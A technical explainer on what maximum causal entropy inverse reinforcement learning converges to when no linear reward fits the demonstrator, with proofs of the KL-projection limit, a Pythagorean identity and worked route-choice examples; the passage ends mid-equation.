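# What maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning converges to when no reward in its class fits the demonstrator

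## Inverse reinforcement learning and what it means for no reward to fit

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes down a reward, which is a number for each situation and action, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. In the inverse problem, someone records the behaviour of a driver or a surgeon, for example, and asks which reward would make it sensible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem under this name in 2000. Economists were already working on a closely related problem, dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both literatures and finds nearly the same mathematics in them.

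Many of these methods consider only rewards that are a weighted sum of a few measured features. There may be no such reward that reproduces the behavior of the person or machine being observed. The fitting procedure generally returns an answer anyway, and characterizing that answer takes some work.

### States, policies and features

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability of starting in each state, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. For a driver crossing a town, the state might be the current road segment and the action the next turn. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The process here stops after T steps.

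A policy gives the probability of each action. A Markov policy depends only on the current state and the time, while a history-dependent policy may depend on the whole history so far. A trajectory is the record of one run, s₁, a₁, …, s_T, a_T, and its probability is the product of the probability of the starting state, the policy's action probabilities and the transition probabilities. The demonstrator is the agent being observed, and π_E is its policy.

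The occupancy measure of a policy gives the probability, at each time step, of being in each state and taking each action there. It does not include which of these events occur in the same run. For example, it includes how often the driver crosses the bridge at step five, but not whether the runs that cross the bridge are the ones that began on the ring road.

Features are measured quantities φ(s, a), such as miles of motorway or number of turns. A reward linear in the features has the form θ·φ(s, a), where θ contains one weight for each feature. The feature expectation φ(π) of a policy π is the expected sum of the feature vector along a trajectory. Suppose one route has 10 motorway miles and 2 turns, another has 4 motorway miles and 6 turns, and a driver takes the first route 70% of the time. The driver's feature expectation is then (8.2, 3.2). If the weights are −1 per mile and −2 per turn,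 the expected reward is θ·φ(π) = −8.2 − 6.4 = −14.6. Two policies with the same feature expectation therefore have the same expected reward under any reward linear in those features.

### Matching features and breaking the tie

Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. If every action earns zero, every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's, so θ = 0 trivially explains any behaviour. Nontrivial rewards also come in large families that imply identical behaviour.

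Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by seeking only a policy whose feature expectations match the demonstrator's. They assumed that the demonstrator was trying, perhaps unsuccessfully, to maximise some linear reward. If the two policies' feature expectations are within a distance ε of each other, their returns differ by at most ε under any weight vector of length at most 1. The algorithm repeatedly finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes an optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the pool. When the margin falls to ε, a suitable random mixture of the pooled policies performs about as well as the demonstrator.

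Abbeel and Ng acknowledged that their algorithm need not recover the right weights. They also considered the case where the features cannot express the true reward. The learned policy then falls short of the demonstrator by at most an amount proportional to the largest error in the linear approximation. This bound does not determine which policy the algorithm returns, because many policies have the same feature expectations and the algorithm has no principled way to choose among them.

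Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered all distributions over paths that reproduce the demonstrator's average features and chose the one with the highest entropy. They reasoned that any other choice would favour some paths over others for no reason found in the features. Entropy is the expected value of −log p and measures how unpredictable a draw is. With natural logarithms, a fair coin has entropy 0.69 and a 90/10 choice has 0.33. When actions have deterministic outcomes, the solution gives each path a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, so paths with equal reward are equally likely and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's odds by about 2.7.

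When outcomes are random, the entropy of a path also includes randomness the agent does not control. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, therefore switched to causal entropy, H(π), which is the expected sum over time of the entropy of each action, given only what the agent knew when it acted. If a driver tosses a coin to choose a branch at a fork, and one branch leads to a second coin toss, the causal entropy is 0.69 + ½ × 0.69 = 1.04. A traffic light that changes at random along the way adds nothing of its own to the sum.

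The 2010 problem is to maximise H(π) over all policies whose feature expectation equals the observed average. This problem contains no reward. The weights come from the method of solving it, which *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) sets out step by step. Each matching constraint receives a Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty for violating it, and in the solution these multipliers appear exactly where reward weights would. So θ is initially a set of multipliers that make the policy's feature expectation match the observed average. Interpreting θ as what the demonstrator wants requires a separate argument.

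Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey gave a separate justification for using the solution as a forecast. Suppose an adversary can choose any demonstrator with the observed feature expectation, and the forecaster's loss is the negative log probability of each action that occurs. The maximum causal entropy policy minimises the worst-case loss. This justification does not require the demonstrator to maximise anything.

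The approach is still in use. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), developed from Stanford courses, teaches the 2008 method alongside Abbeel and Ng's. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) extends the causal version to models of very large populations in which each agent responds to the population's aggregate behavior. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies sampled feature matching to payment fraud.

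### The soft-optimal policy

The policy that solves the 2010 problem has an explicit form. Set V_{T+1} = 0 and work backwards from the last step:

Q_t(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V_{t+1}(s′)

V_t(s) = β log Σ_a exp(Q_t(s, a) / β)

π_θ(a | s) = exp((Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s)) / β)

Here Q_t(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and continuing in the same manner, and V_t(s) is the value of being in state s. This is the soft Bellman recursion. The log-sum-exp in the second line is a smoothed maximum, which is higher when several actions are good. Replacing it with the largest Q_t(s, a) would give ordinary dynamic programming, the standard way to compute an optimal policy. The resulting policy π_θ, called soft-optimal, is the unique policy that maximises θ·φ(π) + βH(π), expected reward plus a bonus for randomness. The 2010 problem allows policies that use the whole history, but if the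 features add up step by step and the transitions are Markov, its solution uses only the current state and time.

An example from the 2008 paper illustrates the recursion. Three equally good routes lead from A to B. One branches off at the first fork, and the other two share a road before they split. If the reward is zero everywhere and β = 1, the shared road has value log 2, because two options remain on it, and the lone route has value log 1 = 0. The soft-optimal policy takes the shared road with probability 2/3, so each complete route gets 1/3. A rival model that values each branch only by its best continuation would give the lone route 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each.

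The temperature β sets how much randomness counts relative to reward. If two actions differ in value by 1, the better one has probability 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.52 at β = 10. At β = 0.1, the worse one almost never occurs. Doubling both θ and β leaves the policy unchanged, so behaviour identifies only their ratio. Analysts usually fix β, so differences in randomness change the size of the fitted weights. Small weights may therefore mean either weak preferences or erratic behaviour.

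### When no reward fits

Varying θ over all its values gives a set of soft-optimal policies π_θ, the model family. Let P_E be the distribution over trajectories that the demonstrator produces, and P_θ the one that π_θ produces. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the problem well-specified if some reward in the chosen class makes the two distributions equal, and misspecified otherwise. Because this definition compares trajectories, the problem can be well-specified even if the two policies differ in states that neither ever reaches. The definition also does not require the demonstrator to have a reward, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour state that they do not assume one in general.

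Trajectory KL divergence, written D(P_E || P_θ), measures the mismatch between the demonstrator and the model. It is the expected value, under the demonstrator, of the log ratio between the demonstrator's trajectory probability and the model's. It is zero when the distributions coincide and positive otherwise. For a single choice that the demonstrator makes 90/10 and the model makes 50/50, it is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2 = 0.37. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51, so the order matters. Transition probabilities are the same in both distributions and cancel in the ratio, which leaves only the difference in how the two policies choose actions. A problem is misspecified when D(P_E || P_θ) is above zero for every θ.

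With no restriction on the reward, even very odd behaviour can usually be fitted. If a Markov policy π has full support, meaning it gives every available action positive probability, then the reward r(s, a) = β log π(a | s) fits it exactly. At the last step Q equals this reward, so V is β times the log of the sum of the action probabilities, which is β log 1 = 0. The same then holds one step earlier, and so on back to the start. With V zero everywhere, the recursion returns exp(r/β), which is π. (If π changes over time, the reward must change with it.) For example, at β = 1, a reward of −0.11 for left and −2.30 for right perfectly fits a driver who turns left 90% of the time and right otherwise. Rawat and Rust call this construction the trivial estimator.

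A misfit therefore needs one of three causes.

In practice, the most common reason that no reward fits is probably that there are too few features. Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 model of driving in Pittsburgh described each path by 22 counts of road and turn types, on a network with over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 possible transitions. A driver heading for one destination could have roughly 600,000 separately adjustable turning probabilities, and there is no reason to expect 22 weights to reproduce them all. As a smaller example, suppose a driver chooses among three roads with tolls of 0, 1 and 2, and the toll is the only feature. For any weight, the square of the model's probability for the middle road equals the product of the other two probabilities. If the driver takes the free road 45% of the time, the middle one 10% and the most expensive one 45%, the square is 0.01 and the product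 is about 0.20, so no weight fits. Feature matching gives θ = 0, which matches the average toll but gives the middle road a probability of one third instead of 10%. Adding a feature that marks the middle road would let the model fit this driver.

Even an unrestricted reward on states and actions can fail to fit a demonstrator whose choices depend on history that the state omits. Suppose a commuter picks one of two routes by coin toss on Monday and repeats it on Tuesday with probability 0.9, and the state records only the day. A soft-optimal policy cannot link the two days, because Tuesday's state is the same whichever route was taken on Monday. The best fit is a fair coin toss on each day, which matches both days' route frequencies exactly but still leaves a trajectory KL divergence of 0.37 from the commuter. Adding Monday's route to the state removes the problem, provided the analyst knows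 to record it.

The remaining reason that no reward may fit is that the demonstrator never takes some actions. With finite weights, the exponential in the soft-optimal policy is never zero, so the model gives every action some probability. A value gap of 5β lowers the probability of the worse action to 0.7%, and a gap of 10β lowers it to 0.005%, but no finite gap makes it zero. If the features can express the gap, the model can get arbitrarily close to the demonstrator as the weights grow without limit. The model is therefore misspecified for a demonstrator that always takes the single best action, even though the method is often introduced as learning from experts. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey assumed full support for this reason, and noted that matching the features approximately rather than exactly avoids the problem.

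Bad judgement alone does not stop a reward from fitting. A driver who misreads traffic, or who plans only one turn ahead, still has a full-support Markov policy as long as choices depend only on the current state and every turn has nonzero probability. The reward β log π then fits that driver perfectly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes behavioural misspecification, where the assumed decision process did not generate the behaviour, from statistical misspecification, where the chosen function class cannot represent it. The driver who misreads traffic is a case of behavioural misspecification without misfit, and the recovered reward is well defined but not the driver's own. From here on, "misspecified" refers only to misfit between P_E and the model family.

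When no reward fits, maximum causal entropy estimation converges, as recordings accumulate, to the policy in the model family with the smallest trajectory KL divergence from the demonstrator. That policy may still predict poorly, because the nearest member of a poor family can be far from the demonstrator. The commuter's model forecasts Tuesday's traffic correctly but does no better than a coin toss at forecasting what any particular commuter who drove on Monday will do. Even a perfect fit would not establish that the fitted weights are the demonstrator's preferences. Rawat and Rust show that rewards which imply identical behaviour under one set of transition probabilities can imply different behaviour under another. For example, two rewards could imply the same choices on every trip a driver has made but different choices once the city closes a bridge.

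## Proof that the limit is the closest policy in KL divergence

The proof depends on one identity. The trajectory KL divergence from the demonstrator to a soft-optimal policy equals the amount by which the demonstrator's expected reward plus entropy falls short of that policy's.

The running example for this proof is a driver with three routes to work: a short clean one, a short hazardous one with an unlit stretch, and a long one. Their lengths are 1, 1 and 2, and length is the only feature. The driver takes the short clean route 80% of the time, the long route 20% and the hazardous route never, so the driver's feature expectation is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. With β = 1, the model gives each route a probability proportional to exp(θ × length). The two short routes therefore always get equal probability, so no θ reproduces the driver's choices.

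### The divergence as a shortfall

Write J(θ, π) = θ·φ(π) + βH(π) for the expected reward of a policy plus its entropy bonus, and J∗(θ) for the largest value of J(θ, π) over all policies. The identity is

D(P_E || P_θ) = [J∗(θ) − J(θ, π_E)] / β

To prove it, start from the formula for the soft-optimal policy, β log π_θ(a_t | s_t) = Q_t(s_t, a_t) − V_t(s_t). Here Q_t is the current reward plus the expected value of the next state. Add these terms up along a trajectory τ whose total feature vector is φ(τ). Most of the values cancel, which leaves

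β Σ_t log π_θ(a_t | s_t) = θ·φ(τ) − V_1(s_1) − Σ_t [V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − E(V_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)]

Each square bracket is the amount by which the next state turned out better or worse than expected. Suppose a drawbridge is open half the time, and arriving there is worth 2 if it is open and 0 if it is closed. The bracket is then +1 or −1 with equal probability. The driver has already chosen the turn by the time the bridge turns out to be open or closed, so the bracket averages to zero under every policy, including one that remembers the whole history. Averaging over the trajectories of any policy π gives

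β E_π[Σ_t log π_θ(a_t | s_t)] = θ·φ(π) − E[V_1(s_1)]

The transition probabilities cancel in the KL divergence from π to π_θ, so it equals the expected sum of log π minus the expected sum of log π_θ. The expected sum of log π is −H(π). Substituting both pieces,

D(P_π || P_θ) = {E[V_1(s_1)] − J(θ, π)} / β

A KL divergence is never negative, so J(θ, π) is at most E[V_1(s_1)] for every policy π. The policy π_θ reaches that value, because its divergence from itself is zero. Hence J∗(θ) = E[V_1(s_1)], and setting π = π_E gives the identity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove the identity for Markov policies, in state and action spaces that may be continuous. It also holds for a demonstrator with memory, because the proof only requires that the next state depend on the current state and action alone.

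In the three-route example, θ = 0 makes all routes equally likely, so J∗(0) = log 3 = 1.099. J(0, π_E) is the driver's entropy, 0.500. The difference is 0.598. Computing the divergence directly gives 0.8 log(0.8 × 3) + 0.2 log(0.2 × 3), which is also 0.598.

### The shared limit of the two estimators

Two procedures for fitting θ are in common use. The feature-matching estimator minimises J∗(θ) − θ·φ̂, where φ̂ is the average feature vector of the recorded trajectories. The likelihood estimator maximises the probability of the recorded actions given the recorded states. With unlimited recordings φ̂ becomes φ(π_E), and the feature-matching loss becomes

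L(θ) = J∗(θ) − θ·φ(π_E) = β D(P_E || P_θ) + βH(π_E)

The second equality rearranges the identity above. The demonstrator's entropy H(π_E) does not depend on θ, so any θ that minimises L also minimises the divergence.

The likelihood estimator's population loss is the expected sum of −log π_θ(a_t | s_t) under the demonstrator, which equals L(θ)/β by the averaged equation in the proof. Both estimators therefore have the same population minimisers, which is part of Theorem 3.1 in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour. The bracketed terms average to zero over all possible trajectories but usually not over a finite set of recordings, so the two estimates can differ when transitions are random. When transitions are deterministic, the bracketed terms are zero and the two losses agree on any dataset up to the factor β.

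Other papers have reached the same conclusion from different starting points. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) derives it as a duality between likelihood and entropy maximisation, for discounted problems with no fixed end. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) describes maximum causal entropy estimation as minimising the forward KL divergence, which is averaged under the demonstrator.

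The theorem also covers behavioural cloning, which fits a policy directly to recorded actions without using rewards. Maximum likelihood over a class of policies with bounded log probabilities is equivalent to feature-matching-style estimation over the rewards β log π, even on finite data. Cloning and inverse reinforcement learning therefore both search for the policy closest to the demonstrator in KL divergence, but they search different sets of policies.

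We still have to show that the estimate from finite recordings converges to the minimiser of L. For each policy, J(θ, π) is linear in θ up to a constant. J∗ is the pointwise maximum of these functions, so it is convex, and so is L. Suppose L has a single minimiser θ_∗. On any small sphere centred at θ_∗, L exceeds its minimum by at least some positive margin. The loss on finite recordings differs from L only by the linear term θ·(φ̂ − φ(π_E)). By the law of large numbers, this term shrinks as recordings accumulate, and eventually it is too small to cancel the margin. The finite-sample loss is then also higher everywhere on the sphere than at its centre, so by convexity its minimiser lies inside. Since the sphere can be arbitrarily small, the estimate converges to θ_∗.

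When transitions are random, the likelihood loss may not be convex, so the convergence proof for the maximum likelihood estimator usually restricts θ to a bounded set. Finite-sample theory covers how quickly the estimates converge.

For the three-route driver, the estimate from 100 trips is −0.52 if 23 of them take the long route, and the estimate from 10,000 trips is −0.67 if 2,030 do. The limit is −0.693.

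### Conditions at the minimum

The projection policy, π_∗, is the policy that attains the minimum, and P_∗ is its distribution over trajectories. The weights θ_∗ that produce π_∗ are the pseudo-true weights. Calling them this does not imply that anyone holds the preferences they represent.

Finding π_∗ requires the slope of J∗. Since J∗(θ′) is a maximum over policies, it is at least the value that π_θ achieves at θ′:

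J∗(θ′) ≥ J(θ′, π_θ) = J∗(θ) + (θ′ − θ)·φ(π_θ)

The right-hand side is linear in θ′ and touches J∗ at θ′ = θ. Because J∗ is smooth when β is positive, its gradient there must be φ(π_θ). The gradient of L is therefore φ(π_θ) − φ(π_E), the model's feature expectation minus the demonstrator's. If L has its minimum at a finite θ_∗, the gradient is zero there, so

φ(π_∗) = φ(π_E)

The projection policy thus reproduces the demonstrator's feature expectation exactly, however badly the model fits in other respects.

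In the example, the model must have a mean length of 1.2, so the long route gets probability 0.2. The other 0.8 splits equally between the short routes, so the projection policy is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The long route is half as likely as either short one, so exp(θ_∗) = 0.5 and θ_∗ = −0.693. Gradient descent from θ = 0 converges to the same value. The model's mean length at the start is 1.333, which is 0.133 too high, so a step of five times the gradient moves θ to −0.667. The next two steps give −0.688 and −0.692.

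The remaining misfit follows from the identity. At θ_∗ the reward terms θ_∗·φ(π_∗) and θ_∗·φ(π_E) are equal and cancel, which leaves

D(P_E || P_∗) = H(π_∗) − H(π_E)

So the misfit equals the projection policy's entropy minus the demonstrator's. In the example, the projection policy has entropy 1.055 and the driver has 0.500, a gap of 0.555 nats (the unit of entropy under natural logarithms). Calculating the misfit directly gives 0.8 log(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.2) = 0.8 log 2, which is also 0.555. The formula also works for the commuter who tends to repeat Monday's route on Tuesday. The projection policy's choices are equivalent to two fair coin tosses, with entropy 1.386, and the commuter's two choices have entropy 1.018. The difference is the 0.37 found earlier.

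The entropy formula also shows why the fitted loss cannot be used to measure the misfit. At the minimum, L(θ_∗) = βH(π_∗), which depends on the demonstrator only through φ(π_E). A second driver who chooses the routes with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 would produce the same weight and the same loss, 1.055, as the driver who avoids the hazard, even though the misfit is zero for the second driver and 0.555 for the first. Telling them apart requires an estimate of H(π_E), which the average features do not provide.

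The identity gives one more result. Apply it to both π_E and π_∗ at an arbitrary θ and subtract. Their features match, so the reward terms cancel again, and the difference is H(π_∗) − H(π_E). By the entropy formula this equals D(P_E || P_∗). Therefore, for every θ,

D(P_E || P_θ) = D(P_E || P_∗) + D(P_∗ || P_θ)

This has the form of Pythagoras' theorem, with KL divergence in place of squared distance. The divergence from the demonstrator to any model is the sum of a part that no choice of weights can remove and a part that measures how far the model is from the best one. The table gives a numerical check at three weights.

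| Weight θ | Route probabilities (clean, hazardous, long) | Loss L(θ) | Divergence from demonstrator to model | Divergence from projection policy to model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.0986 | 0.5982 | 0.0437 |
| −0.693 | 0.400, 0.400, 0.200 | 1.0549 | 0.5545 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.468, 0.468, 0.063 | 1.1586 | 0.6582 | 0.1037 |

In every row, the fourth column equals the fifth plus 0.5545, and the loss equals the fourth column plus the driver's entropy, 0.5004. At θ = −2 the model is noticeably wrong about the long route, but most of its divergence comes from the hazard it cannot represent.

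### Two projections onto one policy

The 2010 derivation chose the policy with the highest causal entropy in the feature-matching set, which contains every policy with the demonstrator's feature expectation. That policy is again π_∗, by the entropy formula. The formula's derivation used only the demonstrator's feature expectation, so it holds for every policy π in the set: H(π_∗) − H(π) = D(P_π || P_∗). The right-hand side is never negative, and it is zero only if π produces the same distribution over trajectories as π_∗.

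In the three-route example, a policy matches the driver's mean length if it takes the long route 20% of the time, so the feature-matching set contains the mixtures (x, 0.8 − x, 0.2) for x between 0 and 0.8. The model family contains the mixtures (p, p, 1 − 2p). These two sets are line segments that cross at one point, (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Entropy maximisation reaches that point by moving along the feature-matching set, and likelihood maximisation reaches it by moving along the model family.

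Csiszár developed the general theory of such projections in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems* (1975). The I-projection of R onto a convex set of distributions is the member Q that minimizes D(Q || R). At most one such Q exists, because the divergence is strictly convex in Q. For every P in the set, D(P || R) is at least D(P || Q) + D(Q || R), and the two are equal when finitely many expectations define the set, as they do here.

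Maximising causal entropy is an I-projection of this kind. The soft-optimal policy at θ = 0, π_0, has the highest causal entropy of any policy, and the identity gives D(P_π || P_0) = H(π_0) − H(π). The policy in the feature-matching set with the highest causal entropy is therefore the one closest to π_0 in KL divergence. By the Pythagorean identity, replacing π_0 with any other member of the model family gives the same closest policy.

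When transitions are random, the log probability of a trajectory includes the bracketed surprises as well as the features, but Csiszár's theorem still applies. It requires the log ratio between the candidate distribution and the starting one to have the same average under every distribution in the set. The surprises don't affect that average because they average to zero under every policy.

Fitting the model family to the demonstrator minimises D(P_E || P_θ) over the second argument with the first fixed at P_E, whereas the I-projection minimises over the first argument with the second fixed. In the lecture slides *Iterative Algorithms with an Information Geometry Background*, Csiszár calls minimising over the second argument a reverse I-projection and identifies maximum likelihood with it. He shows that when a set defined by linear constraints intersects the matching exponential family, both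 projections lead to the point of intersection. Both minimisations therefore give π_∗.

The two minimisations agree only because they are over different sets. Minimising D(P_θ || P_E) over θ keeps the same model family but swaps the arguments, which gives a different problem. In the example, this divergence is infinite for every θ because every model gives the hazardous route some probability and the driver gives it none, so it cannot be used to rank the weights.

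The swapped criterion becomes finite if the driver takes the hazardous route 1% of the time, for example with route probabilities (0.79, 0.01, 0.20). The forward projection is still (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), with a weight of −0.693, but minimising the swapped divergence gives about (0.235, 0.235, 0.529) and a weight of +0.81. The swapped criterion heavily penalises a model for using a route the driver almost never takes, and this family can only make the hazardous route less likely by raising the probability of the long one. The fitted model therefore predicts the long route 53% of the time for a driver who takes it 20% of the time, and its weight has the opposite sign to the forward projection's.

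### When several weights give the same policy

The projection policy is unique except in states that no trajectory reaches, which don't affect its predictions. If some other θ also attained the minimum, the Pythagorean identity would give D(P_∗ || P_θ) = 0, so the two policies would produce the same distribution over trajectories.

The weights need not be unique. Suppose the analyst adds fuel as a second feature, and every route burns one litre per unit of length. Only the sum of the two weights then affects the policy. Weights of −0.693 on length and 0 on fuel fit as well as 10 on length and −10.693 on fuel, though with the second pair the driver appears to like distance. More data cannot determine the individual weights, because the two features never vary separately.

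Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, in general, a change in the weights leaves the trajectory distribution the same exactly when it lies in the kernel of the Hessian of J∗, the set of directions in which J∗ has no curvature. The curvature in a direction ξ depends on how much the choice of action changes the expected total of ξ·φ from that point on, and is zero if no choice ever changes it. In the example with length alone, the curvature at the projection policy is the variance of route length, 0.16, so the weight is unique. With length and fuel together, the curvature is zero in the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount.

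The flat directions are the same at every θ, so an analyst can find them using any convenient θ, without knowing θ_∗. If there are none, L is strictly convex and the pseudo-true weights are unique. Otherwise, the theory still applies to the part of θ that affects behaviour.

Flat directions can also arise without duplicated features. If a driver pays a deposit on entering a district and gets it back on leaving it or at the end of the trip, the rewards at individual steps change but the total for any trip does not, so the deposit cannot affect the policy. This is an example of potential shaping, which assigns a value to each state and adds the expected drop in that value from one step to the next to the reward. According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, potential shaping is the only reward change that leaves the trajectory distribution unchanged, apart from changes to rewards that no trajectory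 includes. A linear model has this ambiguity only if its features can express such a change.

### When no finite weights attain the minimum

So far the proof has assumed that L has its minimum at a finite θ. Suppose a second driver always takes the short clean route. That driver's feature expectation is 1, the lowest possible, and the loss simplifies to L(θ) = log(2 + exp(θ)). The loss falls toward log 2 as θ becomes more negative but never reaches it.

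The model gives the long route a probability of 2.4% at θ = −3 and about 0.002% at θ = −10. The weight diverges to minus infinity while the policy converges to (0.5, 0.5, 0), an even split between the two short routes. The split is even because penalizing length, however strongly, doesn't distinguish the clean route from the hazardous one. The divergence tends to log 2 ≈ 0.693, which is again the entropy of the limiting policy minus the demonstrator's entropy of zero.

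Whether the weights stay finite depends on which feature values other policies can achieve. Suppose that, for some direction u in weight space, a policy π has a larger value of u·φ(π) than the demonstrator does. With finitely many actions entropy is never negative, so J∗(ku) is at least k times u·φ(π), and L(ku) grows at least in proportion to k. The original driver has a mean length of 1.2. A policy that always takes short routes has length 1, so L(−k) is at least 0.2k, and one that always takes the long route has length 2, so L(k) is at least 0.8k. The loss therefore rises in both directions and has a minimum in between. The driver who always takes the short clean route has a mean length of 1, and no policy has a lower one, so the weight can fall without limit.

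In general, a finite minimiser exists exactly when some full-support policy has the demonstrator's feature expectation, even if the demonstrator lacks full support. The original driver never takes the hazardous route, but the policy (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) has full support and the same mean length, so the weight is finite. Ziebart and colleagues accordingly placed their full-support assumption on the model's distribution.

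The limiting policy exists even when the weights do not. Let π_∗ now be the policy with the highest causal entropy in the feature-matching set. It has the demonstrator's features, so for every θ

D(P_E || P_θ) = D(P_∗ || P_θ) + H(π_∗) − H(π_E)

It remains to show that the model family comes arbitrarily close to π_∗. A minimax theorem allows swapping the order of minimising over θ and maximising over policies, so the infimum of L is βH(π_∗). For any sequence of weights along which L approaches this infimum, D(P_∗ || P_θ) tends to zero, and the model's trajectory distribution converges to P_∗.

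The swap needs a suitably convex problem. Gleave and Toyer point out that feature matching is not convex in general when its variables are the action probabilities in each state. Ziebart and colleagues instead used the product of the action probabilities along a whole history as the variable. With this variable, the constraints are linear and causal entropy is concave, so the theorem applies.

This behaviour is familiar from statistics. According to Csiszár's slides, when no strictly positive distribution satisfies the constraints, the constraint set meets the closure of the exponential family in a single point, and the Pythagorean identity still holds. *The MaxEnt extension of a quantum Gibbs family, convex geometry and geodesics* (2014) follows Csiszár and František Matúš in using such closures to define a maximum likelihood estimate when the likelihood has no maximum. The closure consists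 of every distribution P for which the divergence from P to the family can be made arbitrarily small. With finitely many outcomes, this is the family together with its ordinary limits. The projection policy of the driver who always takes the short clean route belongs to the closure, although no finite reward produces it.

The estimated weight can also diverge because the sample is finite, even when the population value is finite. The original driver takes the short clean route on ten consecutive trips with probability 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. An analyst with only those ten trips would get a diverging estimate, although the population value is −0.693.

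The KL interpretation can also fail when actions are continuous. If the demonstrator always chooses one exact steering angle in each state, its entropy relative to a continuous range of angles is minus infinity. Every soft-optimal policy spreads its probability over the range, so every member of the model family is infinitely far from the demonstrator in KL divergence. L(θ) is still finite and can still have a minimiser with matching features, but that policy is no closer to the demonstrator in KL divergence than any other in the family. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore assume finite demonstrator entropy in their excess-risk formula.

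### Bounds on the weights

Bounding the norm of θ keeps the estimate finite. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume such a bound in their finite-sample theorems. If θ_∗ satisfies the bound, the estimator converges to the same policy as it would without it. Otherwise, it converges to the closest policy the bound allows, which generally does not match the demonstrator's features.

Suppose the analyst requires θ to lie between −0.5 and 0.5 for the original driver. The best allowed weight is −0.5, which gives route probabilities of 0.384, 0.384 and 0.233 and a mean length of 1.233 instead of 1.2. The divergence from the driver rises only from 0.555 to 0.558. However, the divergence no longer equals the entropy gap, which is now 0.574. It equals that gap plus the reward difference θ·(φ(π_θ) − φ(π_E)), which is −0.016.

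The Pythagorean identity also weakens to an inequality. If P_b is the trajectory distribution of the best allowed policy, then D(P_E || P_θ) ≥ D(P_E || P_b) + D(P_b || P_θ) for every allowed θ. At θ = 0, the left side is 0.598 and the right side is 0.582. The gap comes from the unmatched feature and equals the distance between the two weights, 0.5, times the excess length, 0.033.

The approximate matching that Ziebart and colleagues suggested has a similar effect, because a tolerance on each feature expectation amounts to a penalty on the size of the weights. With a tolerance of 0.05, the model fitted to the driver who always takes the short clean route has a mean length of 1.05 and a finite weight of −2.25. It takes the long route 5% of the time and divides the rest evenly between the clean route and the hazardous one.

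## How random transitions separate maximum entropy from maximum causal entropy

The projection theorem is a result about the causal model of 2010. The name "maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning" also covers the path model of 2008, which assigns a probability to each whole trajectory directly:

p_θ(τ) = q(τ) exp(θ·φ(τ) / β) / Z(θ)

q(τ) is the probability of the starting state times the transition probabilities along the trajectory, without the policy's action probabilities, and Z(θ) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The two models are the same if every action has only one possible outcome, but if outcomes are random, they generally differ, and the path model then converges to a distribution over trajectories that usually no policy can produce.

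### Deterministic transitions

In the proof of the projection theorem, the log probability of a trajectory's actions was its reward, minus V_1(s_1), minus a sum of surprises, all divided by β. A surprise is the value of the next state minus its expected value. With deterministic transitions every surprise is zero, so a trajectory from a fixed start has probability exp((θ·φ(τ) − V_1(s_1)) / β). This is the path model with Z(θ) = exp(V_1(s_1) / β).

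Gleave and Toyer prove this equivalence for a fixed starting state. When the starting state is random, the causal model leaves its probabilities unchanged, but the path model's single constant Z(θ) shifts probability towards starts with higher values. If two starts are equally likely and have values 1 and 0, the path model with β = 1 gives the first a probability of 0.73. Using a separate constant for each start removes the difference. The 2008 taxi study by Ziebart and colleagues treated the road network as deterministic and predicted each route given its origin and destination, so neither problem arises there.

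In the deterministic case, both models are exponential families. This means the log probability of each outcome is a fixed term, plus the parameters times some statistic of the outcome, minus the log of a normalising constant that depends only on the parameters. The log of that constant is convex in the parameters, and its slope is the mean of the statistic and its curvature is the variance. For the driver with three routes to work, the statistic was route length, and the curvature of 0.16 was its variance.

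The path model keeps this form when transitions are random, because q(τ) does not depend on θ. The causal model generally loses it.

### One decision with a random outcome

Suppose a driver chooses between a main road and a shortcut over a level crossing. The main road saves no time. The shortcut saves ten minutes if the crossing is open and nothing if it is closed, and the crossing is open half the time. The only feature is time saved, in units of ten minutes, and β = 1. The driver chooses without knowing whether the crossing is open and takes the shortcut on 80% of trips, so the feature expectation is 0.4.

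The causal model scores the shortcut by its expected reward, θ/2, and the main road by 0. It fits the demonstrator exactly at θ = 2.77, where exp(θ/2) = 4 and the shortcut has probability 0.8.

The path model compares three trajectories. The main road has weight 1, the shortcut with an open crossing has weight ½exp(θ), and the shortcut with a closed crossing has weight ½. Matching the feature expectation requires

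½exp(θ) / (1.5 + ½exp(θ)) = 0.4

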